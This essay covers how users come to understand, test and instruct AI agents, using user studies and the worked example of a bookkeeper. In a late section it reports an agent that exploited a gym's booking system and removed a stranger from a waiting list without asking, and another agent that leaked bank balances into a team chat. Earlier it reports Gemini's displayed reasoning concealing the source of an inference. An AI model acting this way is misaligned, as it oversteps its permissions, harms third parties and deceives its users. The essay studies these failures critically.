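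Displayed reasoning can sometimes help. In another of the incidents, Google's Gemini told a user that it had inferred something about him, while its displayed reasoning indicated that it was withholding the real source. A contradiction like that is good evidence that something is wrong, but finding none is much weaker evidence that the account is true, because the model also generates the displayed reasoning.

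### When use weakens understanding

Practice may not make up for unreliable explanations, because people who hand over work lose the practice of doing it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) studied this with 54 computer science students, who had up to fifty minutes to build a web game resembling noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. None of the students knew they would be asked questions about the code afterwards.

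The students with the agent finished faster and produced more accurate games, but did much worse on the questions. The gap was more than 0.8 standard deviations, which is large by convention. The students then had to add features with only the chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, but only because they started from better code. When the researchers controlled for the quality of the first version, these students did worse than the others.

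The agent showed its users every edit for approval, with a summary of what it had done. Six students sometimes let edits through by typing the next request, and they averaged 61.5 per cent on the questions. Seven who approved changes file by file averaged 77.7 per cent, which was still below the chatbot group's average. These seven also knew more about web programming to begin with, so their careful reviewing may not explain their higher scores. Six students asked the agent to explain the code, and they averaged only 63.5 per cent, though people may ask for explanations because they are already confused.

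Balepur and colleagues measured students' understanding of their code, not of the agent. The students may have learned a good deal about how the agent responds to requests. But a bookkeeper recognises a duplicate bill because she has gone through the bills herself. After a year of leaving them to the agent, she may know less about the firm's suppliers, even if she has a better idea of how the agent behaves.

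One reply is that the loss of understanding is small compared with the time saved. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 people write one short program alone and another with an AI chatbot, then look for planted errors. Participants found 88.5 per cent of the errors in code they had written alone, 80 per cent in code they had written with the chatbot, and 66.9 per cent in code they had never seen. So people who write code with AI still learn something about it. The chatbot saved them about ten minutes of programming on average, and the later search for errors took only thirty seconds longer.

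That trade-off looks worthwhile for such small tasks, but some participants expected the gap in understanding to grow with larger programs. A chatbot also leaves more of the work to its user than an agent does. Oertel and colleagues also cite an experiment with 21 people that found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI, but an experiment that small could easily miss a real difference.

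A student in the study by Balepur and colleagues gave another reply, asking "What's the point of learning all this" if the AI can build it. There may not be much point for a game, and Balepur and colleagues accept that speed can be enough for a project done for fun. The argument is weaker for payments, because the bookkeeper has to recognise the wrong ones.

Five participants in Oertel and colleagues' study thought their own programming mistakes had taught them where to look for errors later. The bookkeeper could get similar practice without risking money by giving the agent last month's bills with payments switched off and comparing its proposed payments with what she actually paid. Each difference would show her an assumption the agent made or information it lacked. She could also keep doing one supplier's bills by hand, so she still knows what a normal month looks like. Nobody has shown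 that this would be enough, but it would take her perhaps an hour a month.

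## How to check that a user understands

If the bookkeeper writes down what she expects the agent to do with last month's bills before she looks at its proposals, her practice run also tests how well she understands the agent. The firm's owner could use the result to decide whether to connect the payment account. He could also ask her whether she understands the agent, quiz her on the notice, or add a few wrong payments to the proposals and see whether she finds them.

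### Four kinds of evidence

| Evidence, weakest first | What the bookkeeper does | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Her own rating | Says how well she understands the agent | She feels confident | Whether she is right |
| Recall | States the payment limit from the notice | She remembers a fact | Whether she can apply it |
| Prediction | Says what the agent will do with a bill she hasn't seen before | Her idea of the agent works in cases like those tested | Whether she will look at the right moment |
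| Supervised use with planted faults | Reviews a day's work that contains deliberate mistakes | She notices mistakes and stops them | Faults nobody thought to plant, and her attention on an ordinary Friday |

Recall ranks low partly because, as *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out, people can pass a multiple-choice quiz by guessing or by recognising an answer they couldn't have produced. In Rismani and colleagues' experiment, the group that did better on the quiz later made more mistakes. But a recall quiz is quick, and users can't predict what the agent will do if they don't know, for example, that it can make payments.

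A firm could plant mistakes in an agent's work to see which ones a user lets through. It could borrow the format of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, which compared ways of giving permission. Participants went through a simulated day that had 18 actions and took about 15 minutes. The agent sorted their inbox and calendar, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans. Other researchers have planted a dangerous command among an agent's requests.

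For the $20 job in the earlier calculation, the test needs at least six planted faults, because the user had to catch at least 60 per cent of the harmful actions that got past the safeguards. If she catches five out of five, her true catch rate could still be as low as 55 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. If she catches six out of six, the lower limit is 61 per cent. This assumes that the planted faults are as hard to spot as real ones and that she checks no more carefully than usual, though people who know they are being tested probably check more carefully.

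### Why people overrate their understanding

In 2002, the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil published experiments on how well people judge their own understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of memory, describes the procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated their understanding of the workings of 48 things, such as a zip or a can opener. Next, they wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

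In a study by Rozenblit and Keil, people rated their understanding of everyday devices lower after they had tried to explain how the devices work. Rozenblit and Keil called this initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. Most people have used a zip thousands of times, but they may not notice that they can't say how the slider joins the teeth until someone asks.

The illusion was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. The bookkeeper doesn't need to know the agent's mechanism, so she may overrate herself less than these participants did. But her rating could still mislead. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people asked how a device works may instead answer the easier question of whether they can operate it. The bookkeeper gets her accounts done every Friday, so she could easily say she understands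 the agent when she means she can use it. Shome and colleagues found that the novices in their study formed their ideas of the agents from outcomes rather than from clear signals in the product. After ten good Fridays, the bookkeeper would probably rate herself highly even if no supplier had yet sent the same bill twice.

The end of a training video is a particularly bad time to ask users whether they understand an agent. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* cites evidence that people are especially likely to overestimate their understanding when someone has just explained something to them. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, people may also believe they know what they could easily get from a search engine or an AI, so a user who can always question her agent may feel that she already has the answers.

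Self-ratings still carry some information. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, students who used the coding agent recognised that it had weakened their understanding of the code, but preferred it anyway. If the bookkeeper says she is lost, the owner should believe her and help, but her saying that she understands the agent perfectly is weak evidence that she does.

### A prediction test worked through

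Suppose the developer writes 20 scenarios and runs the current version of the agent on each, with payments switched off. In 16 of them the agent asks before acting, and in the other four it acts without asking. A user who knows nothing about the agent can score 80 per cent by predicting "it will ask" every time.

The score therefore needs correcting for what the commonest answer would earn by itself, here called the base rate:

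skill = (accuracy − base rate) / (1 − base rate)

Someone who gets 90 per cent right has a skill of (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5, halfway between the constant answer's score and a perfect score. Someone who gets 80 per cent right has a skill of zero, and a lower score gives a negative skill.

Two users can have the same skill and present very different risks. Suppose both get 18 of the 20 right. The first user's two mistakes were expecting the agent to go ahead when it asked, so she will sometimes stay at her desk unnecessarily. The second expected the agent to ask in two of the four cases where it goes ahead, so she may be at lunch when the payment goes out. The test should report the second user's kind of error separately, and it should include more cases where the agent goes ahead than an ordinary week does. If the agent goes ahead in half of the scenarios, giving the same answer every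 time earns only 50 per cent, and 90 per cent correct gives a skill of 0.8.

A user who gets 20 out of 20 scenarios right may still be wrong in up to about one case in seven. If she would be wrong in a share p of cases, her chance of getting all 20 right is (1 − p)^20, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 14 per cent. To bring this upper limit on her error rate down to 5 per cent, she would need to get 59 scenarios right without an error. Both figures assume that the scenarios are a fair sample of the cases she will meet.

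Users' answers are harder to mark because the agent may behave differently each time it runs the same scenario. If it asks in six out of ten runs, even a user who knows that rate can give only one answer, which will match a given run at most 60 per cent of the time. The developer should run each scenario several times and accept "it varies" as the right answer when the agent's behaviour varies.

Here are four possible items for the bookkeeper, based on the invented notice. For each, she says whether the agent will act, ask first or leave the matter alone, or whether its behaviour varies.

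| Situation | Right answer | What a wrong answer may reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A supplier the firm has paid for years sends a £640 bill with a new account number. | It asks first. | She thinks "known supplier" covers any account. |
| The hinge supplier resends a £480 bill that the firm paid last week, now under a new invoice number. | It varies. The agent may pay again without asking. | She expects it to recognise a duplicate as she would. |
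| On Wednesday she types "Pay what's due" and leaves for a long weekend. A £900 bill falls due on Friday. | It leaves the bill unpaid. | She thinks "due" means due this week. |
| On Monday, early in a long job, she tells the agent not to chase the owner's oldest client. On Thursday she tells it to send first reminders to everyone who is late. | It varies. The agent may email him without asking. | She assumes that an instruction lasts until she withdraws it. |

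To answer the last item, she has to combine two facts from different lines of the notice, that the agent can lose early instructions and that it sends first reminders without asking.

A user who answers "it will ask" to all four questions gets only one right, and this mistake is probably common. In *Assistant or Actor?*, all 20 students named the missing confirmation step as the riskiest part of the email task.

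### How researchers have measured it

Researchers have no standard test of whether people understand an agent, but several studies of related systems offer parts of one. *Understanding the Role of Mental Models in User Interaction* (Vanderlyn, Väth and Vu, 2025) studied 63 people, who each used one of three chatbots that answered questions about business travel. Before and after using the chatbot, participants answered open questions about what they expected and rated their agreement with eight statements, for example that a chatbot can give only general answers. This is more useful than asking people whether they understand, because the researchers knew what each chatbot could do and could compare participants' answers with that.

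One of the chatbots gave a single stock answer and couldn't ask follow-up questions. Among its users, those who had expected answers tailored to their own situation succeeded 39 percentage points less often than those who hadn't. By the end, users' agreement that the chatbot would help them clarify a vague question had fallen by 2.19 points on a five-point scale.

These results fit the idea that wrong expectations cause failures, but some of the differences could be due to chance, because each chatbot had only about 20 users and the researchers compared many expectations and outcomes. One result fits the idea badly, because users who expected only general answers from a second chatbot succeeded about 25 points more often, even though it could give personal ones.

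Vanderlyn and colleagues also warn that asking people about their mental model can change it. If the owner asks the bookkeeper whether the agent can read the archive, the bookkeeper may wonder about it for the first time. This is useful for an employer, although it makes it harder for researchers to measure what people understood before they were asked.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested how well 28 people could predict a language model's answers. Participants saw a yes/no question and the model's answer, then predicted its answer to an altered question. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become a question about a sports car. They later predicted again with the model's explanation available. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent.

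Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict, but a two-point gain in a study of this size could easily be due to chance. The rise in confidence is much clearer, and users who are more confident but hardly more accurate may check less. The results also show why a test needs hard items. When the altered question was close to the original, many people did well by predicting the same answer. When it reversed an assumption in the original, people were right only 36 per cent of the time without the explanation and 40 per cent with it, both below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

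Verheyden and colleagues built a test of how well people understand a dashboard that shows whether a job-matching algorithm treats groups unfairly. Questions about facts carried 16 per cent of the marks, predictions 36 per cent, and explanations in the person's own words 48 per cent. The 70 participants, half of them HR employees and half job seekers, scored a median of 39.6 per cent before using the dashboard and 43.2 per cent afterwards. Their ratings of their own understanding correlated more strongly with their familiarity with fairness measures (0.51) than with their test scores (0.26).

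Of the 70 people, 42 correctly named the group that the algorithm treated worst, but neither test scores nor self-ratings predicted who would. The main predictor was the time they spent on the task. This is a problem for anyone who wants to require users to pass a test of understanding. Verheyden and colleagues explain that the dashboard showed the worst-scoring groups at a glance, so people could find the answer without understanding the measures. A test with planted faults could have the same problem. If the planted payment is for £9,000 and the others are around £300, anyone can spot it without understanding the agent.

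*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) adds a measure of confidence to its "Mental Model Quiz". Participants rated how sure they were about true and false statements before and after using a chatbot. The quiz covered their task, not the chatbot, but the format would work well for questions about an agent. A bookkeeper who is certain that the agent can't read the archive is at more risk than one who is unsure and therefore likely to check.

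*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) is the study closest to agents. Sixteen users of coding agents each supplied a recording of their work. The researchers built a simulated version of each user and replayed part of the recorded session with three agents. Participants first predicted how they would rank the agents, then ranked them after reading the replays with the agents' names hidden. Fourteen of the 16 ranked the agents differently than they had predicted, and ten changed their first choice.

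Random guessing would produce about the same figures. Three agents can be ranked in six ways, so about 13 of 16 people would guess the ranking wrong, and about 11 would guess the first choice wrong. The participants had used coding agents before, yet their predictions seem to have been almost uninformative. But the replays lasted at most three turns, and people's preferences between similar agents may be unstable. The study also asked participants which agent they would prefer, not what an agent would do. *SWE-WhatIf* compares agents rather than testing users, but a developer could adapt it to test users by stopping a replay before a risky step and asking what the agent will do next.

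### Checks in finance, aviation and medicine

Other fields have had to decide how much proof of understanding to demand.

| Check | What the person does | What a pass proves | What happens on failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU appropriateness test for complex financial products | Answers the firm's questions about their knowledge and experience | They reported relevant knowledge or experience | The firm must warn them, but they may still be able to buy |
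| EU online exam for drone pilots | Answers 40 multiple-choice questions, with a pass mark of 75 per cent | They know basic rules and safety facts | They may not fly the drones it covers until they pass |
| Type rating for aeroplane pilots | Passes a theory exam and a practical test, including emergencies | They could handle that type of aircraft on the day | They may not fly that type as a qualified pilot |
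| Teach-back in medicine | Repeats the information in their own words | They grasped the explanation at that moment | The clinician explains it differently and checks again |

The appropriateness test in MiFID II, the EU's investment law, is the weakest barrier of these. It applies when a firm sells a complex product without advice, and the firm running the test profits from the sale. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, advises firms to balance clients' opinions of their own knowledge with more objective questions.

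Under EU Regulation 2019/947, whether someone has to take an exam before flying a drone depends on the risk. People can generally fly a drone lighter than 250 grams without taking the exam. The equivalent for agents would be to let anyone use an agent that only reads and summarises, and to test people before their agent can make payments or send messages. But the drone exam mostly tests recall, so passing it is weak evidence of how well someone can fly in a gust of wind.

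A pilot's type rating comes closest to what a user of agents needs, because it covers a particular aircraft and the test includes faults introduced by an examiner, such as an engine failure. Under EU rules, ratings for airliners last a year, and pilots must pass another check to keep them. Flight simulators are expensive, but users can practise cheaply on the agent itself with its payments switched off.

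The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality presents teach-back as a check on how well the clinician explained, not as a test of the patient. The owner could ask the bookkeeper what she would tell the person covering her holiday about bills with new account numbers. If she gets it wrong, the owner would first check whether the notice was unclear.

### Objections to testing users

A test shows what the bookkeeper can do when she is trying, but she may be much less careful in her everyday work. Airports address this problem by projecting fake images of weapons onto the X-ray pictures that security staff are checking. An agent's harness could similarly add a fake duplicate to the proposed payments once a month and block it if she approves it. She might then start to dismiss real mistakes as drills, so the harness should tell her immediately after her decision whether the mistake was real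 or a drill.

Updates are a harder problem. Suppose a new version changes the agent's behaviour in four of the 20 scenarios. In two it now goes ahead where it used to ask, and in the other two it now asks where it used to go ahead. It still asks in 16 scenarios overall, so its general habits look the same. But a user who used to predict all 20 correctly now gets 16, and her skill drops from 1 to 0 because she would do as well by always guessing that the agent asks. *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI* describes the limits of what these systems can do as uneven and changing. Vanderlyn and colleagues cite experiments by Bansal and others in which changes to an AI system harmed its work with people when those changes went against what people expected.

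Aviation has a partial answer, which is to train pilots who move to another variant of the same aircraft only on the differences. A developer could run all the scenarios on the old and new versions, and retest users only on those where the agent's behaviour changed. In this example the bookkeeper would answer four questions, which might take her five minutes.

This works only for changes that the scenarios cover. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows mathematically that someone who has watched an AI system in one setting may be unable to work out what it will do in another, because different internal models of the world can produce the same behaviour in the first. The observer can sometimes still rule out particular actions, which might be enough for the bookkeeper. But if she wants to rule out a payment to a stranger, setting a limit in the harness is safer than relying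 on a prediction.

Tests can also keep out people who would have managed well. In the study by Verheyden and colleagues, 22 of the 70 participants reported feeling overwhelmed, and some lost marks because they hesitated to write down answers, although their other answers were insightful. Someone who reads slowly or is working in a second language could fail a written test and still spot every wrong payment on a bank statement. Spoken questions or a practice day would be fairer. Instead of being excluded, a user who fails could keep the agent with fewer permissions and try again next week.

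Companies that sell agents gain little from a demanding test, because customers who fail will use the product less or go elsewhere. An easy test would also help a company after an accident, since the company could point out that the customer had passed. The skill formula offers some protection against easy tests. If companies had to publish the base rate along with the pass mark, anyone could see that an 80 per cent pass mark is no evidence of understanding when giving the same answer every time also scores 80 per cent. It would be better still for an outside body to write the scenarios and compare users' results with the agent's mistakes that they later miss.

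### Tying permissions to demonstrated understanding

No deployed agent appears to test whether users understand it before letting them widen its permissions. The training duty in the EU's AI Act doesn't require a test either. Verheyden and colleagues propose short quiz questions inside the tool, with an explanation when the user gets one wrong. An agent could ask these questions just before a permission changes.

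When the bookkeeper tries to turn off approval for payments, the agent's settings page could ask her what the agent would do in five payment scenarios, most of them cases where it goes ahead without asking. If she got one wrong, the page would show her what the agent does, and approval would stay on for that kind of payment. Her answers about payments would not affect whether the agent may send reminders. If an update changed how the agent handles payments, approval would turn back on until she answered the questions whose answers had changed.

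The five questions would mainly catch people with a badly wrong idea of what they are about to allow, such as a user who thinks the agent will still ask about new account numbers after she has turned approval off. They can't prove that a user understands the agent, because someone who got all five right could still be wrong in up to 45 per cent of cases like the ones in the questions. For a firm with more at stake, the owner could add the practice day with six planted faults.

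Nobody has shown that such a gate would reduce harm, and the dashboard study is a reason to doubt that it would. A developer could test this by giving the questions to a random half of its new users and comparing how many wrong payments each half lets through over the next three months.

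## How to instruct an agent

A user who can predict what her agent will do still has to tell it what she wants. The bookkeeper might type, "Sort out the overdue invoices." She wants the agent to remind customers who are late in paying. But the firm also has overdue invoices of its own to pay. The agent could also "sort out" an invoice in several ways, by paying it, chasing it, writing it off or putting it on a list.

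### The parts of an instruction

A complete instruction has five parts. The goal is the result the user wants, and the limits are what the agent must respect or avoid. Background facts are what the agent needs but can't find in its files. The finishing condition sets when the agent should stop and gives the user something to check. The last part covers when the agent should ask the user questions.

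Here is the bookkeeper's order again, part by part. Mr Hale is the owner's oldest client.

| Part | What she writes | What the agent might do without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Remind customers whose invoices are more than 14 days overdue on Friday 9 October. | Pay the firm's own overdue bills |
| Limits | Send each customer the standard first reminder, once. Don't offer discounts, threaten legal action or make payments. | Offer 10 per cent off for quick payment |
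| Background facts | Mr Hale has promised to pay on 30 October, so leave him out. We have two customers called Patel, so go by invoice number. | Chase Mr Hale, or the wrong Patel |
| Finishing condition | You have finished when every overdue invoice has either a reminder or a reason for not sending one. Give me a list of both. | Send reminders every day until people pay |
| When to ask | Ask me before you write to anyone who has disputed an invoice. | Send a reminder in the middle of an argument about a cracked worktop |

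The new version has about 90 words instead of five. Her real aim is to get the firm paid, but that depends on the customers, so it would be a poor way to define when the task is finished. An agent with a goal it can't reach by itself has no obvious point to stop, and it may look for other ways to reach that goal.

"Don't make payments" is still only an instruction, so if she wants to be sure, she has to disconnect the payment account.

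### Why something is always missing

Even 90 words of instructions leave some cases unresolved, such as a customer who has paid half of an invoice or a company with three email addresses. Each sentence she adds raises new questions, such as whether a complaint about the colour of a door counts as disputing the invoice. She will also leave out things that everyone in the office knows, because they seem too obvious to mention.

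*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example from a Microsoft prototype for working with agents. Participants asked it how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The question didn't specify where the family lived, and the agent assumed that one participant wasn't a Washington state resident.

Collecting the facts an agent needs for a task can also be more work than doing the task. Mint reports that Jesse Levey, who founded a health company, tried to have an agent manage his three children's activities. He started typing out a typical week's schedule, but gave up when he thought about the team apps, calendars and group chats that held the rest of the information, which he estimated at "maybe like 65 different apps".

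Small gaps in an instruction add up quickly. If it leaves ten choices open and the agent guesses each one correctly 95 per cent of the time, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. If the user specifies five of them, the chance that the other five are all right is 0.95^5, or about 77 per cent.

This assumes that the guesses are independent, and often they aren't. An agent that takes "overdue invoices" to mean the firm's own bills will get most of the later choices wrong too. When mistakes cluster like this, more jobs come out perfect, but the others go badly wrong. If each of ten guesses has a 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance of a perfect job ranges from 50 per cent, if no two mistakes ever occur in the same job, to 95 per cent, if they always occur together.

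Which choices the user settles matters a great deal. Say the agent has a 99 per cent chance of guessing each of nine choices correctly, but a 60 per cent chance with the tenth, whether to remind Mr Hale. Its chance of getting all ten right is then about 55 per cent. Settling five of the easy choices raises this to only 58 per cent, while one sentence about Mr Hale raises it to 91 per cent. The bookkeeper should therefore focus her instructions on whatever would surprise a competent stranger.

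### When the agent should ask

An agent can fill the remaining gaps by asking, but every question takes up the user's time. It should ask when

p × C > Q

where p is the chance that its guess is wrong, C is the cost of a wrong guess and Q is the cost of the question.

If a question takes the bookkeeper two minutes, Q might be £1. Suppose the agent has a 30 per cent chance of choosing a greeting she dislikes, and she would put the harm at about 50p. The expected loss is 15p, which is less than Q, so the agent should send the email without asking. If the agent has only a 5 per cent chance of being wrong about reminding a customer, but a wrong reminder would lose the firm a £2,000 job, the expected loss is £100. That is more than Q, so the agent should ask.

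How much a question disrupts the work depends on when the agent asks it. If the bookkeeper is at lunch, one question can hold up the whole job for an hour. Several questions asked at once interrupt less than the same questions spread over an afternoon, and two participants in the study by Mozannar and colleagues said they would prefer them that way. Some questions are also worth more than the formula suggests because their answers settle other choices too, such as "Do you mean money we owe or money customers owe us?"

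The agent's estimate of p is the weak point. An agent that has misread an instruction may not be unsure about it, so it sets p near zero and continues without asking. Telling it "Ask me if you're unsure" doesn't help in that case. A safer instruction names a condition the agent can check, such as "Ask me if two customers have the same surname."

### The gym class and the bank balances

In August 2026, an Australian man whom the reports call Andrew asked his AI agent to book him into a gym class. It was an OpenClaw agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI. The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system* reports that the agent first told Andrew it had found a way to book classes weeks further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew then asked about the waiting list for a class later that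 week. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, so it removed the person at the top of the list and told Andrew he had moved from fourth place to third. It described the removal as a test. Andrew told it to put the person back, but it couldn't.

Reports differ on what Andrew asked for. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, he asked whether there was a way to move up. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked the agent to move him up. If he only asked whether it was possible, the agent could have said yes and waited. The instruction "Find out whether I can move up, but don't change anything yet" would have made this explicit. He could have written it without any idea of what the agent might do, whereas to write "Don't cancel other people's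 places" he would have had to think of that method first.

If Andrew did tell the agent to move him up, it should still have asked what he was willing to let it do. Most people would object to removing a stranger, the agent couldn't undo the removal, and Andrew could have answered a question in a few seconds. As in the earlier calculation, the harm has to include the stranger's loss.

Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), treated the case as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves the objective but conflicts with what the user intended. The agent had already told Andrew that it could get round the gym's booking limit, which was a warning. If he had replied "Stick to the gym's rules", the instruction would have covered the waiting list as well.

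A missing fact seems to have caused the bank-balance case, which Mint reported in October 2026. Shane Mac, who runs a start-up, had two agents from SpaceXAI. The one he called "Personal CFO" could read his bank accounts, and "Chief of Staff" had access to his company's Slack, a workplace chat service. An employee warned him that his bank balances, regular bills and the costs of building work on his house had appeared in a team chat. The agent had confused chat groups with similar names, and Mac wrote afterwards that it had "handled an ambiguous instruction badly".

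Mac had little reason to notice the ambiguity, because he knew which group he meant. He also thought he had kept his personal and work affairs separate. A human assistant with the title "Personal CFO" would understand not to share details of the boss's savings with the office, but to an agent the title is just more words in its context. The agent's read-only access to the accounts prevented it from moving money but not from disclosing what it read.

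A general request to ask when in doubt might not have helped, because the agent may have found a match and had no doubt about it. The instruction "Before you post anything about money, show me the name and members of the group" probably would have helped. Elsewhere in the same article, an agent organising a birthday party made a similar mistake by merging two children with the same first name into one guest. The mother caught it because she checked the list.

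### Forms an instruction can take

A user can convey the same goal, limits and facts in several forms.

| Form | What it lets her express | What it costs her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single message | The goal, and any facts and limits that come to mind | A minute or two, plus repairs if she forgot something |
| Dialogue with clarifying questions | Preferences she didn't think to mention | Interruptions, and delays when she is away |
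| Plan she edits before work starts | Methods, the order of steps and who does what | Reading and judging a plan for each job |
| Written specification | Exact requirements and how to check them | Much more thought before any work starts |
| Standing instructions in a file | Facts and rules that hold across jobs | Upkeep, and more text for the model to process every time |
| Demonstration | A routine that is easier to do than to describe | Doing the whole job once |

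A single message is enough when mistakes have minor consequences. But a user who gets a bad result may not know what to change, which leads to the "prompt gambling" that Shome and colleagues saw among novices.

**Clarifying questions.** Mozannar and colleagues tested how much an agent gains from a user who knows things it doesn't. They used 162 tasks from GAIA, a set of difficult questions for AI assistants that often require web searches and work with files. A language model played the user and had notes on how a person had solved each task. The agent got 30.3 per cent of the tasks right alone and 51.9 per cent with the simulated user. It asked for help in only 10 per cent of the tasks, and usually just once in each of those.

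The agent's questions could account for only about ten of the 21.6 percentage points gained, even if every request for help had turned a failure into a success. The simulated user also gave feedback on plans before the work began, and in 18 per cent of tasks it supplied the final answer because the agent had none. It sometimes gave away the correct answer by accident, despite instructions to guide the agent indirectly. The experiment supports involving an informed user, but it is weaker evidence for having the agent ask questions.

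Real users seem to want agents to ask more questions. Mozannar and colleagues designed their prototype to interrupt as little as possible, but five of the 12 people who tried it for an hour wanted it to ask more often when a task was vague. One thought it should ask about the user's budget and whether they were vegan before searching for restaurants.

**Editable plans.** Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to let users edit an agent's plan. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying off a credit card. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could correct each action as it came up, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

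One plan was seriously flawed because it put two currency trades into a single step, although the agent could carry out only one action per step. The task always failed when participants couldn't edit the plan, and succeeded 10 to 13 per cent of the time when they could, so most of them failed to fix the flaw. Editing did harm when the plan was already good. In an alarm-setting task, success fell from 95 to 75 per cent when participants could edit the plan and the agent then worked alone. Across the six tasks, average plan quality fell from 3.8 out of five to between 3.6 and 3.7. Editing was also mentally demanding, and it didn't make participants any better at judging which plans to trust.

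Correcting the agent's actions during the work helped more in one task, a trip to Japan, where the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Success rose from 6 to 23 per cent when participants could step in. Across all six tasks, though, none of the four arrangements was significantly more successful than the others.

These participants were carrying out requests that the researchers had written, so their edits could fix or damage the plan but not add wishes of their own. The agent also ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models. A current agent would probably write better plans, leaving users with fewer flaws to fix and more chances to make the plans worse.

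People with their own goals use plans differently. In the Magentic-UI study, participants mostly edited plans to add personal preferences, though the agent didn't always follow their changes. In *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024), 16 researchers worked on questions from their own projects, once with an ordinary chat and once with an editable plan. They could change the plan after seeing the first results and assign steps to themselves. They edited 28 of the 86 steps that they and the agent completed. When asked how easily they could steer the system, they gave the plan a median rating of 4 out of 5 and the chat a 3, and nobody rated the plan lower.

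However, the 16 researchers in the study did not rate the results as significantly more useful. They may have gained only a sense of control, though a study this small could easily miss a moderate improvement. The chat didn't show an editable plan, so Feng and colleagues can't tell how much of the benefit came from having one and how much from being able to change it midway.

The bookkeeper should edit a plan when she has information the agent lacks, such as Mr Hale's promise. If she only wants to tidy the wording, she might do better to leave the plan alone.

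**Specifications and demonstrations.** A written specification is meant to settle everything in advance. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) took 138 programming tasks from real projects for *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. Many of the original requests were too vague to test, and some had no description, so they had a model rewrite each one as a specification with six headings, including the expected behaviour, the observed behaviour and the steps to reproduce the problem. The new versions averaged 212 words.

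But the model had the finished solution when it wrote them, whereas a bookkeeper has to write hers before the work is done. She may discover some of her requirements only when she sees a result she dislikes. The effort makes most sense for a job the agent will repeat, or one where she can say exactly what a correct result looks like.

Demonstration has the least evidence. Magentic-UI can turn a completed job, including the user's messages along the way, into a saved plan that the user can edit and run again. This is close to teaching by example, but Mozannar and colleagues left it out of their user study, which was too short to test it. A single example also doesn't show the user's reasons. If the bookkeeper skips Mr Hale in October, the agent can't tell whether to skip him in November.

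Gloaguen and colleagues tested standing instructions, kept in AGENTS.md and similar files, by running four combinations of agent and model on their 138 tasks with the developers' file, a file written by the agent, and no file. The success rate was 2.4 per cent higher on average with the developers' files and 2 per cent lower with the agents' files than with no file, but neither difference was statistically significant. Agents generally followed the instructions, which led them to explore and test more, and costs rose by over 20 per cent.

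*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no clear effect from standing information in 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex on 17 tasks. Success rates stayed between 53 and 59 per cent with or without it. The study was small and would have missed even a 30-point effect about two times in five. Khatri examined the runs that nearly succeeded and concluded that the agents lacked skill, not information. One agent built the whole feature but introduced a bug that better instructions would probably not have prevented.

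A warning about slow tests does seem to have changed how an agent worked. A project's file said that its full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.7 times per attempt without this file and 2.4 times with it, and attempts with the file took about a quarter less time. These differences come from no more than five tasks and were not statistically significant. They fit the advice in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) that narrow rules plausibly have a role in preventing particular failures, but that each rule needs evidence that it is worth the permanent burden it adds.

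Both experiments mainly measured whether the code passed its tests. By that measure, a file that stopped an agent from emailing Mr Hale would have shown no benefit. The results are a good reason not to fill a file with general description, but they provide little evidence about limits and preferences, which would make up most of the bookkeeper's file. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that people write down only requirements the agent wouldn't find elsewhere, such as unusual conventions. That would include "We have two customers called Patel" but not "Be accurate and professional".

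### When standing and fresh instructions conflict

Suppose the bookkeeper's file says "Never send reminders to Mr Hale", and on Friday she types "Remind everyone who is more than 14 days late." People usually let a later instruction override an earlier one, and a specific instruction override a general one. Here those two habits conflict. A colleague would probably leave Mr Hale out or ask, but she can't count on the agent to do the same.

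If the bookkeeper's standing file conflicts with what she types, the agent may not follow the instruction she expects. In Khatri's experiment, the standing file went into the system prompt for Claude Code but into the user's message for Codex. System-level text takes priority over what the user types, so the outcome of the same conflict could depend on where the harness puts the file. Khatri didn't test conflicts, so this is only a possibility, but the bookkeeper could easily check it on her own agent with sending switched off.

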